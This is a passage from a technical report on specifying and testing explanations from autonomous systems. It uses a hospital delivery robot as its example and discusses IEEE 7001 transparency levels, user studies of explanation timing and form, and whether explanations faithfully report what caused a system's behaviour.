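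> If a robot loses its position during a delivery and does not recover it within 20 seconds, the operator's map shall display a message, with a tone, within a further 10 seconds. The message shall state that the robot has lost its position and needs a porter, and shall give its last confirmed position, its cargo and the time the delivery is due. The requirement is met if (a) the correct message appears on time in at least 198 of 200 simulated losses of position, and (b) at least 18 of 20 trained operators, each supervising ten simulated robots, send a porter to the right place within 30 seconds of the message.

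The thresholds are invented, and the hospital would have to set its own based on how much harm a missed message could do. It is important that criterion (b) measures an action. "Operators rate the message at least 4 out of 5 for helpfulness" would be just as measurable, but a highly rated message can still send the porter to the wrong floor.

### Changing the design instead

Calculating the deadline can also show that no explanation can solve the problem. If a porter sometimes takes six minutes, the antibiotic will sometimes be late even if the message appears instantly. The hospital then has to change something else, for example by routing robots with urgent cargo away from corridors where they tend to lose their position.

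Obaidi and colleagues include this possibility in their method for writing requirements. An engineer can meet an explanation need with a direct reply to the user, an explanation inside the product, or what they call "system adaptation", a change to the system that prevents or reduces the need. Choosing among these before writing anything keeps the engineer from assuming that every question needs more on-screen text.

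Wet floors are a good candidate for adaptation. Suppose the incident records show that most wet-floor stops happen between six and seven in the morning, when the cleaners mop. The engineers could write a message that asks the operator to reroute the robot, but the operator would read it several times every morning. Or they could load the cleaning schedule into the route planner so that the robot avoids those corridors at that hour. This takes more work up front but no attention afterwards, and the requirement for the message then only has to cover occasional spills.

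A change like this can remove one person's need for an explanation and leave another's in place. A nurse may now wonder why the morning delivery takes a longer route. If the robot retries without telling anyone whenever its sensors fail, the operator has one fewer message to read, but the maintainer may never find out that a sensor is wearing out, so the robot should still log the failure.

### Ten properties of a well-written requirement

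Obaidi and colleagues also offer help with the wording. In June 2026 they published a guideline of ten properties that a good explainability requirement should have:

- **Unambiguity, objectivity and terminological clarity.** Avoid vague words such as "fast" or "intuitive", avoid judgements such as "good", and define the terms.
- **Clarity, understandability and readability.** Write short, active sentences in plain language.
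- **Structuredness.** Follow a template.
- **Singularity.** Describe one thing, and split anything that has several goals.
- **Verifiability.** Give measurable criteria, such as times, counts or percentages.
- **Completeness.** State the actor, the trigger, what the system does and the expected outcome.

Completeness and singularity conflict, as the long requirement for the operator shows. A workable rule is that each requirement should cover one person, one situation and one question, and be complete within those limits. The visitor's question about whether the robot is about to move then gets its own requirement.

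To compile the list, Obaidi and colleagues screened 70 papers and used eight, interviewed three software developers, and asked 20 practitioners to rate 21 candidate properties. The practitioners often rated correctness among the most important, but the group left it out because nobody can judge from the text alone whether a requirement matches what people need. This is reasonable for a writing guide, but a requirement can then have all ten properties and still be pointless. For example, a requirement that the robot tell the operator within two seconds, in plain words, whether a bed or a person is in the way would easily pass, even if the operator didn't need to know.

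To test the guideline, the group built it into a tool in which the language model GPT-4o-mini drafts a requirement, checks it against the ten properties and suggests revisions. Six practitioners each wrote three requirements by hand and then three with the tool. The average time fell by 23.5%, from 1 minute 51 seconds to 1 minute 25 seconds. Eighteen developers then rated both sets of requirements. Their ratings showed no significant difference in how well formulated the requirements were or how much they would help with implementation.

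The time saving is uncertain. Everyone wrote by hand first, so some of the gain may be practice, and the statistical model put the saving anywhere from nothing to 57%. A saving of 26 seconds is also small compared with the time needed for interviews, since a single one took over half an hour in the group's comparison of elicitation methods. The 18 raters' scores showed no significant difference in quality, but that doesn't establish that the two sets were equally good. The practitioners had the guideline even when they wrote by hand, so the experiment measured the effect of the tool and can't show whether the guideline helps.

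Some drafts were poor even with the tool. One was a requirement for in-app explanations to make a mathematics app's interface easier to understand. It did not specify which parts were confusing, when the explanations should appear, or how to check the result. It has the same fault as "the robot shall explain its stops". A newer model might have flagged the gaps, but an engineer would still have had to find out what confused the users.

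### IEEE 7001 and its levels

Engineers can start from IEEE 7001-2021, the final version of the transparency standard that Winfield and colleagues described in draft. IEEE published it in March 2022 and offers the text free of charge (IEEE, 2022). The standard sets out levels of transparency for five stakeholder groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5, so a system can score high for one group and low for another.

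The levels for users below follow the August 2021 draft, as quoted in *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024). That paper found no significant changes relevant to its study in the published text. The right-hand column applies the levels to the delivery robot.

| Level | What users get | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | Staff can only watch what it does |
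| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, including scenarios | A guide to the reasons for stops and what to do about each |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulator in which one of ten robots loses its position |
| 3 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of the latest activity | The operator selects robot 7 and asks why it stopped |
| 4 | On request, a brief and immediate explanation of what the system does in a given situation | The operator asks what robot 7 would do if the lift were out of service |
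| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A running account that gets shorter when several robots stop at once |

Winfield and colleagues note that the levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can provide level 3 without level 2. Levels 1 to 3 all seem worth having for the delivery robot, but none of them would guarantee the message about a lost position. Level 3 gives the operator an answer on request, but an operator who hasn't noticed that robot 7 has stopped won't ask. Level 5 would cover the case but requires far more than one well-timed message. The levels are a good checklist of facilities, but engineers still have to derive the requirement for a particular situation from the task.

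For accident investigators, the levels do build on one another. Level 1 is a recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident. Level 2 adds a time-stamped log of sensor readings, commands and movements, level 3 adds high-level decisions in a standard format, level 4 adds the reasons for those decisions, and level 5 adds tools for visualising the log. Winfield and colleagues stop at level 3 for their cleaning robot because it has few behaviours and does not learn. There is a good case for using level 4 for the delivery robot. When it misreads a half-open fire door as a wall and ends up behind a linen trolley, a level 3 log shows that it changed its route at 10:02, and a level 4 log adds that it did so because it took the door for a wall.

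The other groups mostly need design features and documents. Level 1 for the public requires the robot to be recognisable as a machine. Certifiers need descriptions of the system and of how the developers validated it, and at level 3 they also need a simulation model. Lawyers can call for an ethical risk assessment at level 2 and complete audit trails at level 4.

Engineers can use the same scale to write a System Transparency Specification, which sets the levels a planned system must reach and gives the reasons, including why higher levels are unnecessary. They can also use it to write a System Transparency Assessment, which records the levels an existing system reaches and the evidence for each. For the hospital's robots, a specification might require level 3 for users because operators have to tell one kind of stop from another. Two years later, assessors might find a good guide and a simulator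 but no way to ask a robot why it has stopped. The system would then be at levels 1 and 2, but not the required level 3.

Both documents contain far more information than the word "compliant". Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot with only a user manual would comply. Winfield and colleagues themselves call a bare statement of compliance misleading. A hospital buying robots should ask for the level reached for each group and the evidence behind it.

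### Meeting a level with information that nobody understands

The levels are testable because the assessor decides, yes or no, whether the required property is demonstrably present. This is also their weakness, because a manufacturer could claim level 1 with a 300-page manual that no porter finishes, or level 3 with a "why" button that returns "Localisation covariance exceeded threshold".

Schor and colleagues heard much the same worry from people who build such systems. They surveyed 40 designers, including developers and managers, and interviewed 22 of them about levels 1 to 3. Each interviewee considered one level in one of two scenarios from the standard, content moderation or credit scoring. Only four found the level appropriate as written, and half found it appropriate only under certain conditions. A software engineer pointed out that level 1 specifies neither who the users are nor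 what they need to know, and when asked whether a system provides accessible information, said "can't answer that question." The engineer suggested imagining a malicious colleague who implements the specification to the letter in the most unpleasant way possible.

Defenders of the standard can reply that its definition of transparency requires information to be in a form meaningful to the person who receives it, so the unreadable manual provides no transparency and fails level 1. Winfield and colleagues also describe the standard as an umbrella for more precise versions in particular fields, such as healthcare, and Schor and colleagues accept that many standards are not meant to give detailed design guidance.

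The definition answers the criticism that the standard permits gibberish, but it doesn't help an assessor decide less obvious cases. The levels for users include no measure of whether a form is meaningful. They don't specify a number of readers, a task readers should be able to do afterwards, or a pass mark, so two honest assessors could read the same manual and disagree. Healthcare-specific rules might provide such a measure, but IEEE lists no active projects for the working group that wrote the standard.

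The hospital can close it by setting its own acceptance criterion for each level. To test the level 1 guide, porters could read it, watch recordings of stopped robots, and decide which ones to report. If most of them don't report the robot that has lost its position, the hospital has not reached level 1 in any sense that would help patients, even though it has a guide.

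## Choosing what an explanation says, when and in what form

The message about a lost position was fairly easy to specify because one person needed it, only one response made sense, and it had to appear within ten seconds of the robot stopping its attempts to recover its position. Most explanations leave the designer more choices. The robot could report what it is doing or why, before or after it acts, on a screen or aloud. Experiments with drivers, passengers and robot operators give some guidance, though many measured which explanations people liked rather than what people did in response.

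### What a message can contain

At 10:09 the delivery robot is standing behind the linen trolley. A message about the stop could answer any of six questions.

| Question | Possible answer | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| What is it doing? | "Stopped in passage B" | The person can't see the robot |
| Why? | "Trolley in the way" | The reason changes what the person should do |
| Why not something else? | "Main corridor closed at fire door 3" | The person expected a different action |
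| What next? | "Will wait until the trolley moves" | The person is deciding whether to wait |
| How sure? | "Position known to within 3 metres" | The person would act differently if the robot were less sure |
| What must the person do? | "Move the trolley" | Only one response makes sense |

The best-known comparison of "what" and "why" explanations is a driving-simulator study at Stanford. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a 12 km course in a car that braked by itself when an obstacle suddenly appeared. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", which is a "how" message in the paper's terms but a "what" message in the table above. A second group heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard both, and a fourth heard nothing.

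Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard the reason, "Obstacle ahead". But drivers felt worst when they heard both messages and best when they heard only the reason. Koo and colleagues therefore suggest giving both in safety-critical situations and only the reason in others.

The safety result is weaker than its reputation. Of the six driving measures in the experiment, which included collisions and missed stop signs, only road-edge excursions differed significantly. It is also odd that a message about braking would affect steering. Koo and colleagues suspect that "Car is braking" encourages drivers to leave responsibility to the car, but they did not test this. The more useful lesson is that people did not drive best with the message they liked best, so engineers who rely on a satisfaction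 survey can pick the wrong message.

Daronnat et al. (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, found that explanations describing the situation had a more positive effect on participants than ones prescribing an action. An operator may have information the robot lacks, such as that a porter is already on the way, and can use it alongside a description to decide what to do. A visitor in the robot's path usually has only one sensible option, so a short instruction is better in that case.

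### Why this action and not that one

People who ask why a robot did something often have an alternative in mind. An operator who asks why robot 7 is in passage B probably means "Why isn't it in the main corridor?" A contrastive explanation answers this kind of question by giving only the differences between what the system did and what the person expected.

For a planner that adds up costs, the difference is a subtraction. Suppose the robot compares routes by expected minutes. Passage B takes 6 minutes to drive, with no waiting. The lobby takes 4 minutes, plus about 5 minutes of waiting for people during visiting hours:

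$$C_{\text{lobby}}-C_{\text{passage}}=(4-6)+(5-0)=3\ \text{minutes}$$

The route through the lobby takes less driving time, but the passage saves more than that in waiting time. The explanation needs to mention only the waiting time, as in "Avoiding the lobby: visiting hours add about 5 minutes." If both routes use the same lift, it doesn't affect the choice, so the message need not mention it.

Asking a contrastive question can also expose an error that the explanation "Trolley in the way" would not reveal. If the operator selects the main corridor on the map and asks why the robot didn't take it, the answer might be "Wall detected at fire door 3 at 10:02. Hospital map shows a door there." The operator can then open the camera image from 10:02, see the half-open door and put the corridor back on the robot's map.

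The hard part is identifying which alternative the person has in mind. The robot can assume the usual route or let the operator select one. If the planner never evaluated that route, the robot should calculate its cost now and state that it did so after the choice was made, because the comparison did not influence that choice. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) recommends a related feature, a "what if" mode in which operators can compare several solutions.

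### Three levels of agent transparency

Chen and colleagues, most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, wanted a checklist of what an operator should be able to find out about an autonomous agent. They adapted Endsley's three parts of situation awareness:

- **Level 1** covers the agent's current state, goals and proposed actions. Robot 7 has stopped in passage B and is on its way to Ward 5.
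- **Level 2** covers its reasoning and the constraints it is working under. A trolley is in the way, and the planner has ruled out the main corridor.
- **Level 3** covers what it expects to happen, including the chance of success and any uncertainty. A new route would get the delivery there at 10:18, give or take two minutes.

In Endsley's model, people need the earlier levels to reach the later ones, but an interface can skip a level. For example, Chen and colleagues say an operator under time pressure may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome. Their model has no level for what the person should do, because it describes the agent, so an engineer who uses it as a checklist has to add that.

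The model does not assume that more transparency produces more trust, because an operator who learns that an agent is unreliable should trust it less. Chen and colleagues also expect extra information to add to workload. A system can partly offset this by doing calculations for the operator, such as showing an arrival time instead of a distance and a speed.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues later summarised military simulations that support the model. These tested the Autonomous Squad Member, a ground robot that accompanies infantry, and IMPACT, a planning system for controlling several unmanned vehicles. As the agents became more transparent, operators consistently performed better and considered them more trustworthy. This is encouraging because using IMPACT is similar to the hospital operator's job, although the team was testing its own model.

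A recent experiment with drivers gave a less favourable result. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulated self-driving car that failed, without warning, to respond to six hazards. A windscreen display showed nothing, coloured boxes around everything the car had detected, its planned path for the next few seconds, or both the boxes and the path. Drivers could spot a failure by noticing that a pedestrian had no box or that the planned path ran through a pedestrian.

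Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situation awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, and 0.45 points higher than drivers who saw both the boxes and the path, on a scale up to 7. Compared with no display, trust was 15.5 points higher with the path alone and 20.8 points higher with both, on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91. Showing both therefore produced the most trust, even though the car was failing, and less awareness than showing the boxes alone. The bright green path may have drawn drivers' attention away from missing boxes, but the experiment didn't test this. It also had only 12 drivers per display, and the type of display had no significant direct effect on whether they took over in time.

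Tanevska, Ratheesh Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a larger online study of the amount of information, with 206 participants. Some saw a minimal interface, similar to a satnav, and others saw everything the car was processing and what it would do next. Participants followed two illustrated stories. In one, another car cut in on a highway. In the other, the autonomous car slowed down in a suburb for no visible reason, and then a school came into view. After each scene, participants chose what they would do, with options ranging from letting the car carry on to taking over.

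The amount of information made no significant difference to how people moved between relaxing, paying attention and taking over (p = 0.33 on the highway and 0.59 in the suburb), but the setting did. When the other car cut in on the highway, people who had been relaxed took over more often with the full interface (34.3% against 19.7%), but people who had already been alert took over less often (33.3% against 51.5%). The paper's abstract lists transparency among the factors that changed behaviour, but the paper's tests don't support that.

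The amount of information may still matter. Participants clicked through still pictures and could take as long as they liked to read a crowded screen, so the study largely removed the time pressure that makes crowding a concern for designers of real displays.

### Before, during, after or on request

Timing can matter as much as content. In *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019), 32 people each took four rides in a simulated, fully self-driving car. On one ride, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained each unexpected action 7 seconds beforehand, as in "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it gave the explanation within a second of acting. On the fourth, it explained what it wanted to do and then asked for permission.

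People trusted the car significantly more when it explained its actions beforehand than on any of the other three rides. Average trust across the rides with explanations before or after the action was not significantly higher than trust with no explanations. Du and colleagues conclude that an explanation has to come before the action to raise trust. Anxiety and workload didn't differ significantly. Participants considered the car less intelligent when it asked permission than when it explained in advance, though they ranked the two about equally for trust when comparing the rides directly.

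The events also differed between rides, which may account for some of the difference in trust. For example, the car that explained in advance met an oversized vehicle, while the car that explained afterwards met a truck that had stopped abruptly. Explaining first is still sensible when the system has time. The delivery robot can signal a turn several seconds ahead, but it can't announce in advance that it will stop for a bed that has just come round the corner.

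Explanations given after an action can still be useful. Du and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which explaining a request to take over the wheel after it was made did not raise trust significantly but did make people feel they understood the system better. This fits Endsley's view that explanations of past behaviour mainly build mental models.

Engineers also need to decide what a system should report during a long task. Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues (2026) tested an in-car assistant in *What Are You Doing?* that handled requests such as finding a contact's address and planning a charging stop on the way. With 45 participants, they compared reporting the assistant's plan and results as it worked with acknowledging the request and then staying silent until it had finished.

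Updates made the assistant seem much faster, with an effect of 1.01 standard deviations. They also increased trust (0.38) and slightly reduced the effort people reported (−0.26), even when people were doing a simple lane-keeping task at the same time. Updates may have reduced effort because silence can take up attention if people keep wondering whether the assistant has understood them.

Some events may not need a message. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) gave 41 young adults rides in a simulated driverless car. One version commented immediately on every event. The other spoke immediately about an emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a blocked drop-off point or a later arrival time, and said nothing about a mild slowdown, or about roadworks and a pedestrian that the passenger was already watching.

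The selective version cut perceived interruption from 3.71 to 2.14 on a seven-point scale and left trust unchanged, but average usefulness fell from 4.51 to 3.71. Usefulness fell because the version left out some events, since delayed messages remained about as useful as immediate ones. Silence about the pedestrian reduced usefulness from 4.71 to 2.39, and passengers didn't consider it any more appropriate than speaking. Passengers could see the pedestrian but couldn't tell whether the car had detected the pedestrian too. One participant said silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event."

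Hamid and colleagues tested only one selective treatment for each event, so the study compares two complete policies and can't show whether a delayed message about the pedestrian would have worked. The ratings also depended on context. Passengers found the emergency-vehicle message slightly more interruptive in the selective version (2.46 against 1.90), although its wording and timing were the same in both versions. The differences for the other five events were much larger, between 1.46 and 2.27 points.

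In the on-road study in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024), people also preferred explanations in risky traffic to a continuous stream. Explanations on request let people choose when to get them. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (2025), drivers kept steadier control with a conversational assistant that waited for them to speak first than in the two comparison conditions. One possible reason is that they saved their questions for easier stretches of road. For the hospital operator, explanations on request suit "why" and "why not" questions about a robot they are already looking at, but not urgent stops.

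### Text, speech, light and movement

Kirmayr and colleagues base their use of sound and screen on multiple resource theory, which holds that tasks interfere less when they use different senses. Speech leaves the eyes free, but it doesn't stay available as a display does. A display can also show where something is, but people have to look at it. Sound and screen work well together when the sound directs attention to the screen, which is why the lost-position message combines a tone with text on the map.

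The best form also depends on the content. In *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022), people were more satisfied with visuals alone for explanations of what the car had detected or what that meant, but preferred visuals with speech for explanations of what would happen next.

Light works at a distance and in any language, but people need a key if it signals more than a few states. Still, in the laboratory part of *Visual Feedback for In-Car Voice Assistants*, 18 of 24 participants preferred coloured ambient light to conventional visual feedback or none. On the delivery robot, one light for "about to move" and another for "staying here" are probably enough.

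People also read a robot's movements, whether or not anyone designed them as messages. A robot that slows down early and keeps to the left shows an approaching visitor where to walk before any text is legible. But a robot that always gives way teaches the people it meets every day to step in front of it. Some earlier controllers prevented this by making the robot unpredictable, at a cost in trust. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, built one that weighs the two aims explicitly:

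$$C=\beta\,C_{\text{influence}}+(1-\beta)\,C_{\text{trust}}$$

The controller accounts only for trust when $\beta$ is 0, and only for its influence over the other person when $\beta$ is 1. In repeated lane merges, it performed about as well as controllers that relied on unpredictability, and people trusted it significantly more. A hospital should still keep $\beta$ near zero, because saving a minute on a linen delivery isn't worth making a patient on crutches guess whether the robot will stop.

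### Attention as a budget

Every message costs the operator time, but it can also save time that the operator would have spent finding out what was wrong. Let $r$ be the seconds needed to read a message, $p$ the chance that the operator would otherwise investigate, and $k$ the seconds an investigation takes. The message saves attention on average if

$$pk>r.$$

Suppose checking a camera takes 40 seconds. When a bed is in the way, the operator checks only one stop in 20, so a message that takes 5 seconds to read saves an average of 2 seconds of checking. If the operator would investigate every lost position, a message that takes 8 seconds to read saves a net 32 seconds each time. A message that takes longer to read than it saves may still be worthwhile if it prevents a serious error, but few messages about beds do that.

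The average doesn't show what happens when messages arrive together. Suppose a fire-alarm test closes several doors and three robots stop at once. The requirement for a lost position allows the operator 30 seconds to notice the message, read it and act. If each message takes 5 seconds to read, the operator can read all three in 15 seconds, leaving 15 to notice the messages and act. If extra detail raises the reading time to 12 seconds per message, reading alone takes 36 seconds, and the operator misses the deadline even if every added sentence is accurate and useful.

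More information can also lower performance by burying the fact that matters or drawing the user's eyes to the wrong part of the scene. The remedy is to put the decisive fact first, sort simultaneous messages by urgency and keep other details available on request.

### One stop, four messages

Robot 7 is carrying an antibiotic due on Ward 5 at 10:20. It misread the fire door at 10:02 and stopped behind the trolley at 10:09. Four people need to know something about this stop.

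| Person | When and in what form | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Text on the map with a tone, after 30 seconds without movement | "Stuck behind a trolley. Antibiotic due on Ward 5 at 10:20. Reroute for delivery at 10:18, or send a porter for about 10:25." |
| Nurse in the corridor | Text on the robot with a steady amber light, straight away | "Trolley in the way. Please move the trolley, not the robot." |
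| Maintenance engineer | Fault report, the same afternoon | "Robot 7 classed fire door 3 as a wall at 10:02. Map shows a door. Third time this week. The other nine robots run the same software and read the door correctly." |
| Investigator | Time-stamped record, on request | "10:02:14 fire door 3 classed as wall. 10:02:15 main corridor ruled out, passage B chosen. 10:09:31 stopped, trolley 0.6 m ahead. 10:10:01 message shown to operator. 10:10:40 operator selected reroute." |

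The message gives the operator a choice and the consequences of each option, because only one option meets the deadline. The 30-second wait avoids messages about trolleys that somebody moves straight away. The message leaves out the fire door because the operator doesn't need that detail to choose between rerouting and sending a porter, but operators can get it by asking why the robot isn't in the main corridor.

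The robot's screen shows a request for help because the nurse can solve the problem faster than anyone else. The message also includes a warning not to shove the robot, because shoving can make it lose track of its position. The message doesn't mention the antibiotic, because people in the corridor can read the screen and don't need to know that the robot is carrying medicine. A visitor who can't see the screen would need a short spoken version as they approach.

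The trolley is irrelevant to the maintenance engineer because the robot was right to stop for it. The fault lies in the earlier misreading. Comparison with the other nine robots suggests a problem with a sensor on robot 7 rather than with the software they all share. None of this is urgent at 10:09, and a report that groups three similar errors is more useful than three separate alarms.

The investigator needs a record of the whole sequence, including what the operator saw and when, because nobody can judge the operator's decision without knowing what was on the screen. This record should link to the raw sensor data and be the source of the other three messages. The nurse's message gives the trolley as the reason, while the engineer's gives the door. Both are true, but messages written separately could easily start to contradict each other.

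### Adapting explanations to the individual

These messages differ by role, but a system could also adapt them to each person. Kaufman (2025) argues for this in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, criticizing most research on driverless cars for treating all people and situations alike. The *When2Talk* results give some support to this argument. The more participants trusted automated vehicles beforehand, the more appropriate they found the selective version compared with the talkative one (r = 0.79). People with little prior trust wanted more confirmation that the car had detected things.

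Needs also change with experience. In interviews, participants in the study by Kirmayr and colleagues wanted detailed updates at first and shorter ones once the assistant had proved reliable, but they wanted the detail back for unfamiliar, ambiguous or high-stakes requests. A hospital operator in their second year would probably have similar preferences for the robots' explanations.

But these findings concern preferences, and the drivers in the Stanford simulator drove best with a message they disliked. Shortening explanations as trust grows could also remove information just when an operator has stopped checking. If robot 7 used to report every reroute and now doesn't, silence could mean either that it hasn't rerouted or that the system left out the report as unnecessary for this operator.

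Personal versions also make the system harder to run and test. At a shift handover, the two operators might have seen different accounts of the same stop. An investigator would need to know which version was on the screen. If the hospital tests each version with 20 operators, as in the lost-position requirement, four versions need 80 operators. A system that estimates how much someone trusts it also has to collect data about that person, and the estimate may be wrong.

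The hospital would do better to adapt explanations to the role and the situation, then let operators choose from two or three tested levels of detail. Participants in both studies asked for similar control, either a quieter setting or an easy way to override automatic changes. A new operator could start with a reason under every routine message and turn the reasons off after a month. The lost-position message would stay the same at every setting.

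## Checking that an explanation reports the real cause of the behaviour

All four messages about robot 7's stop depend on the robot's software recording the right cause, but the software may record the wrong one. Suppose a robot stops because its depth sensor misreads reflections from a freshly mopped corridor floor as an obstacle. The cleaner is standing a metre away, and the operator's map shows "Stopped for a person." The operator sees the cleaner on the camera and leaves the robot alone, because stops for people normally clear by themselves. The robot stays where it is after the cleaner walks off. With the right explanation, the operator would have rerouted it straight away.

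Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports the factors that produced the behaviour, and plausibility is how right it sounds to the person who receives it. Suppose a robot stops on an empty floor because of a phantom obstacle. "Stopped for a person" is plausible but unfaithful. "Stopped for an obstacle 0.6 metres ahead" would be faithful, even though it would look absurd beside a camera image of the empty floor.

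A faithful explanation can still be false about the corridor, which had no obstacle in it. An engineer should check both faithfulness and truth, because the two problems need different repairs. If the message is faithful but false about the corridor, the sensor needs attention, and if it is unfaithful, the fault is in the software that writes the explanations.

Leue and colleagues propose making correctness part of the definition of explainability, so that a system with fluent but wrong explanations would not count as explainable. They also allow for one system to explain another, in which case somebody has to check that the two agree.

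### Traces, summaries and attributions

Systems that choose by explicit rules offer the strongest guarantee that an explanation gives the real cause. Luckcuck and colleagues base their design for the nuclear rover on a belief-desire-intention agent, a program that turns sensor readings into logical statements, called "beliefs", and uses them to choose among plans that engineers wrote in advance. The explanation component logs each belief and the plan it triggered. If the log records that "obstacle ahead" triggered "stop", that is why the program chose to stop. Engineers can also use a model checker, a tool that works through every possible run of the program, to prove that its decisions have certain properties.

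The guarantee covers only the steps that follow from the belief. In this design, machine learning still does jobs such as recognising objects in images, and the trace can't show why a classifier reported an obstacle. Careless wording can also misrepresent a faithful trace. If a message template turns every obstacle near a detected person into "Stopped for a person", the operator's screen will show the wrong cause even though the log is faithful.

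Many robots instead use a learned policy, a neural network that maps the robot's observations to actions. An engineer can summarise the policy by fitting a small decision tree to the network's choices, but this only guarantees a measured rate of agreement between the two. If the tree matches 970 of 1,000 logged choices, the other 30 may be the unusual ones that people ask about. The tree can also match for the wrong reason. Cleaners usually stand next to floors they have just mopped, so a tree that splits on "person nearby" would predict most wet-floor stops correctly, even though the wet floor caused them.

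People can also learn a policy by watching examples. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, participants watched a one-minute video of a self-driving car on a highway and then predicted what it would do in other scenes. Good predictions would show that participants had learned the pattern of behaviour, but not necessarily its cause, because the tree that splits on "person nearby" would also produce good predictions on most mornings.

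Attribution methods trace a single decision back to parts of the input. Kim and Joe (2022), in *An XAI method for convolutional neural networks in self-driving cars*, fed a network an original image and altered versions of it, then compared the values in its last hidden layer to find which parts of the image mattered. This measures how sensitive the network is to those alterations. But blanking out a patch of floor produces an image unlike anything in the training data, so the network may be reacting to the blank patch rather than to the loss of the floor. A large change inside the network also may not change how the vehicle moves.

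### Concepts that the planner has to use

Engineers can also build the explanation into the decision itself. Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional did this with CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), published in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the team inserted a module into the middle of an existing neural-network planner. The module translates the network's internal signals into named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must use those concepts to choose the car's path, and the car displays them as it drives. The team trained the module on 130 million scenes with labelled concepts and designed it to copy the original planner's decisions.

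CW-Net's explanation is tied to the decision and not written afterwards. Tomov (2026), who works at Motional and helped lead the research, calls it "causally faithful" in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* and reports that CW-Net drove within 1% of leading planners.

During testing, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle, although no such vehicle existed. This explanation was faithful because it reported what the planner was responding to, even though it was wrong about the road. The engineers needed this information to address the fault, which the operator's plausible but unfaithful explanation would not have helped them fix.

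The car also kept stopping for a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, but the display showed that it wasn't. According to MIT News, the planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency-braking procedure stopped the car. MIT News attributes the failure to a model that wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, but Tomov writes that the car did detect the cyclist and the planner didn't base its decisions on this.

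The cyclist test also shows that CW-Net's guarantee covers only the planner. Tomov writes, "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it", but here the car braked because of a backup system that uses no concepts. Luckcuck and colleagues warn more generally that if part of a system operates separately from the components that decide and explain, its behaviour will be hard to explain. Their remedy is to send all of the system's information to one place. On the hospital robot, a bumper switch that cuts the motors must therefore write to the same log as the planner.

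A concept's score can also carry information that its name doesn't describe. For example, the score for "close to cyclist" might rise slightly on wet roads, and the planner might learn to use that. Researchers call this information leakage, and MIT News reported in March 2026 that another team working on concept-based models had not yet solved it. Labels that an engineer adds to a finished network, without forcing the network to use them, give even less assurance. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) notes that such explanations are not always faithful, and that many methods assume the network's concepts will match human expectations.

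The MIT and Motional team also found that CW-Net improved people's predictions of the car's behaviour, both among safety drivers on a private track and among non-experts in a larger online study. This is good evidence that the explanations were useful, but the evidence that they were faithful comes from how the planner is built and from trials such as removing the cone.

### Driving models that write out their reasons

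A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in camera images, writes text about the scene and produces a path for the car. NVIDIA presents its Alpamayo model as one that explains its decisions to enable "transparency and safety auditing" (*Which self-driving car AI models can generate a written explanation*, 2026). An auditor can use the text only if it reports what determines the path.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this on four models, two of them versions of Alpamayo. They left the images alone and edited each model's own text before it produced a path. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one saying that the way was clear. Any change of wording can nudge a model's output, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning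 and subtracted its effect:

$$\Delta = D(a_{\text{edited}},\,a_{\text{own}})-D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},\,a_{\text{own}})$$

Here $a_{\text{own}}$ is the path the model produces from its own text, and $D$ measures how far apart two paths are. Changing the text's meaning moved the path much less than blanking the cameras did. Most edits would look small next to such a drastic change, but the pattern held across models and benchmarks.

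The explanations could still be correct despite this result, because the sight of a pedestrian might produce both the sentence "slowing for a pedestrian" and a slower path. The sentence would then name the real cause without influencing the path. Manalu and colleagues therefore also edited the camera images to erase a total of 425 objects that three models had cited, and let each model write new text and choose a new path. From both kinds of test together, they conclude that the models' stated reasoning is only weakly coupled to their driving.

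Testing only a model's text doesn't show whether its explanations match its driving. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about causes, such as whether the car would still have moved off if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, and four did worse than chance. The researchers also checked whether the models' paths changed correctly when the question changed the scene. Across models, accuracy on the questions was not statistically related to accuracy on the paths. Some models changed their paths too much, while others barely changed them.

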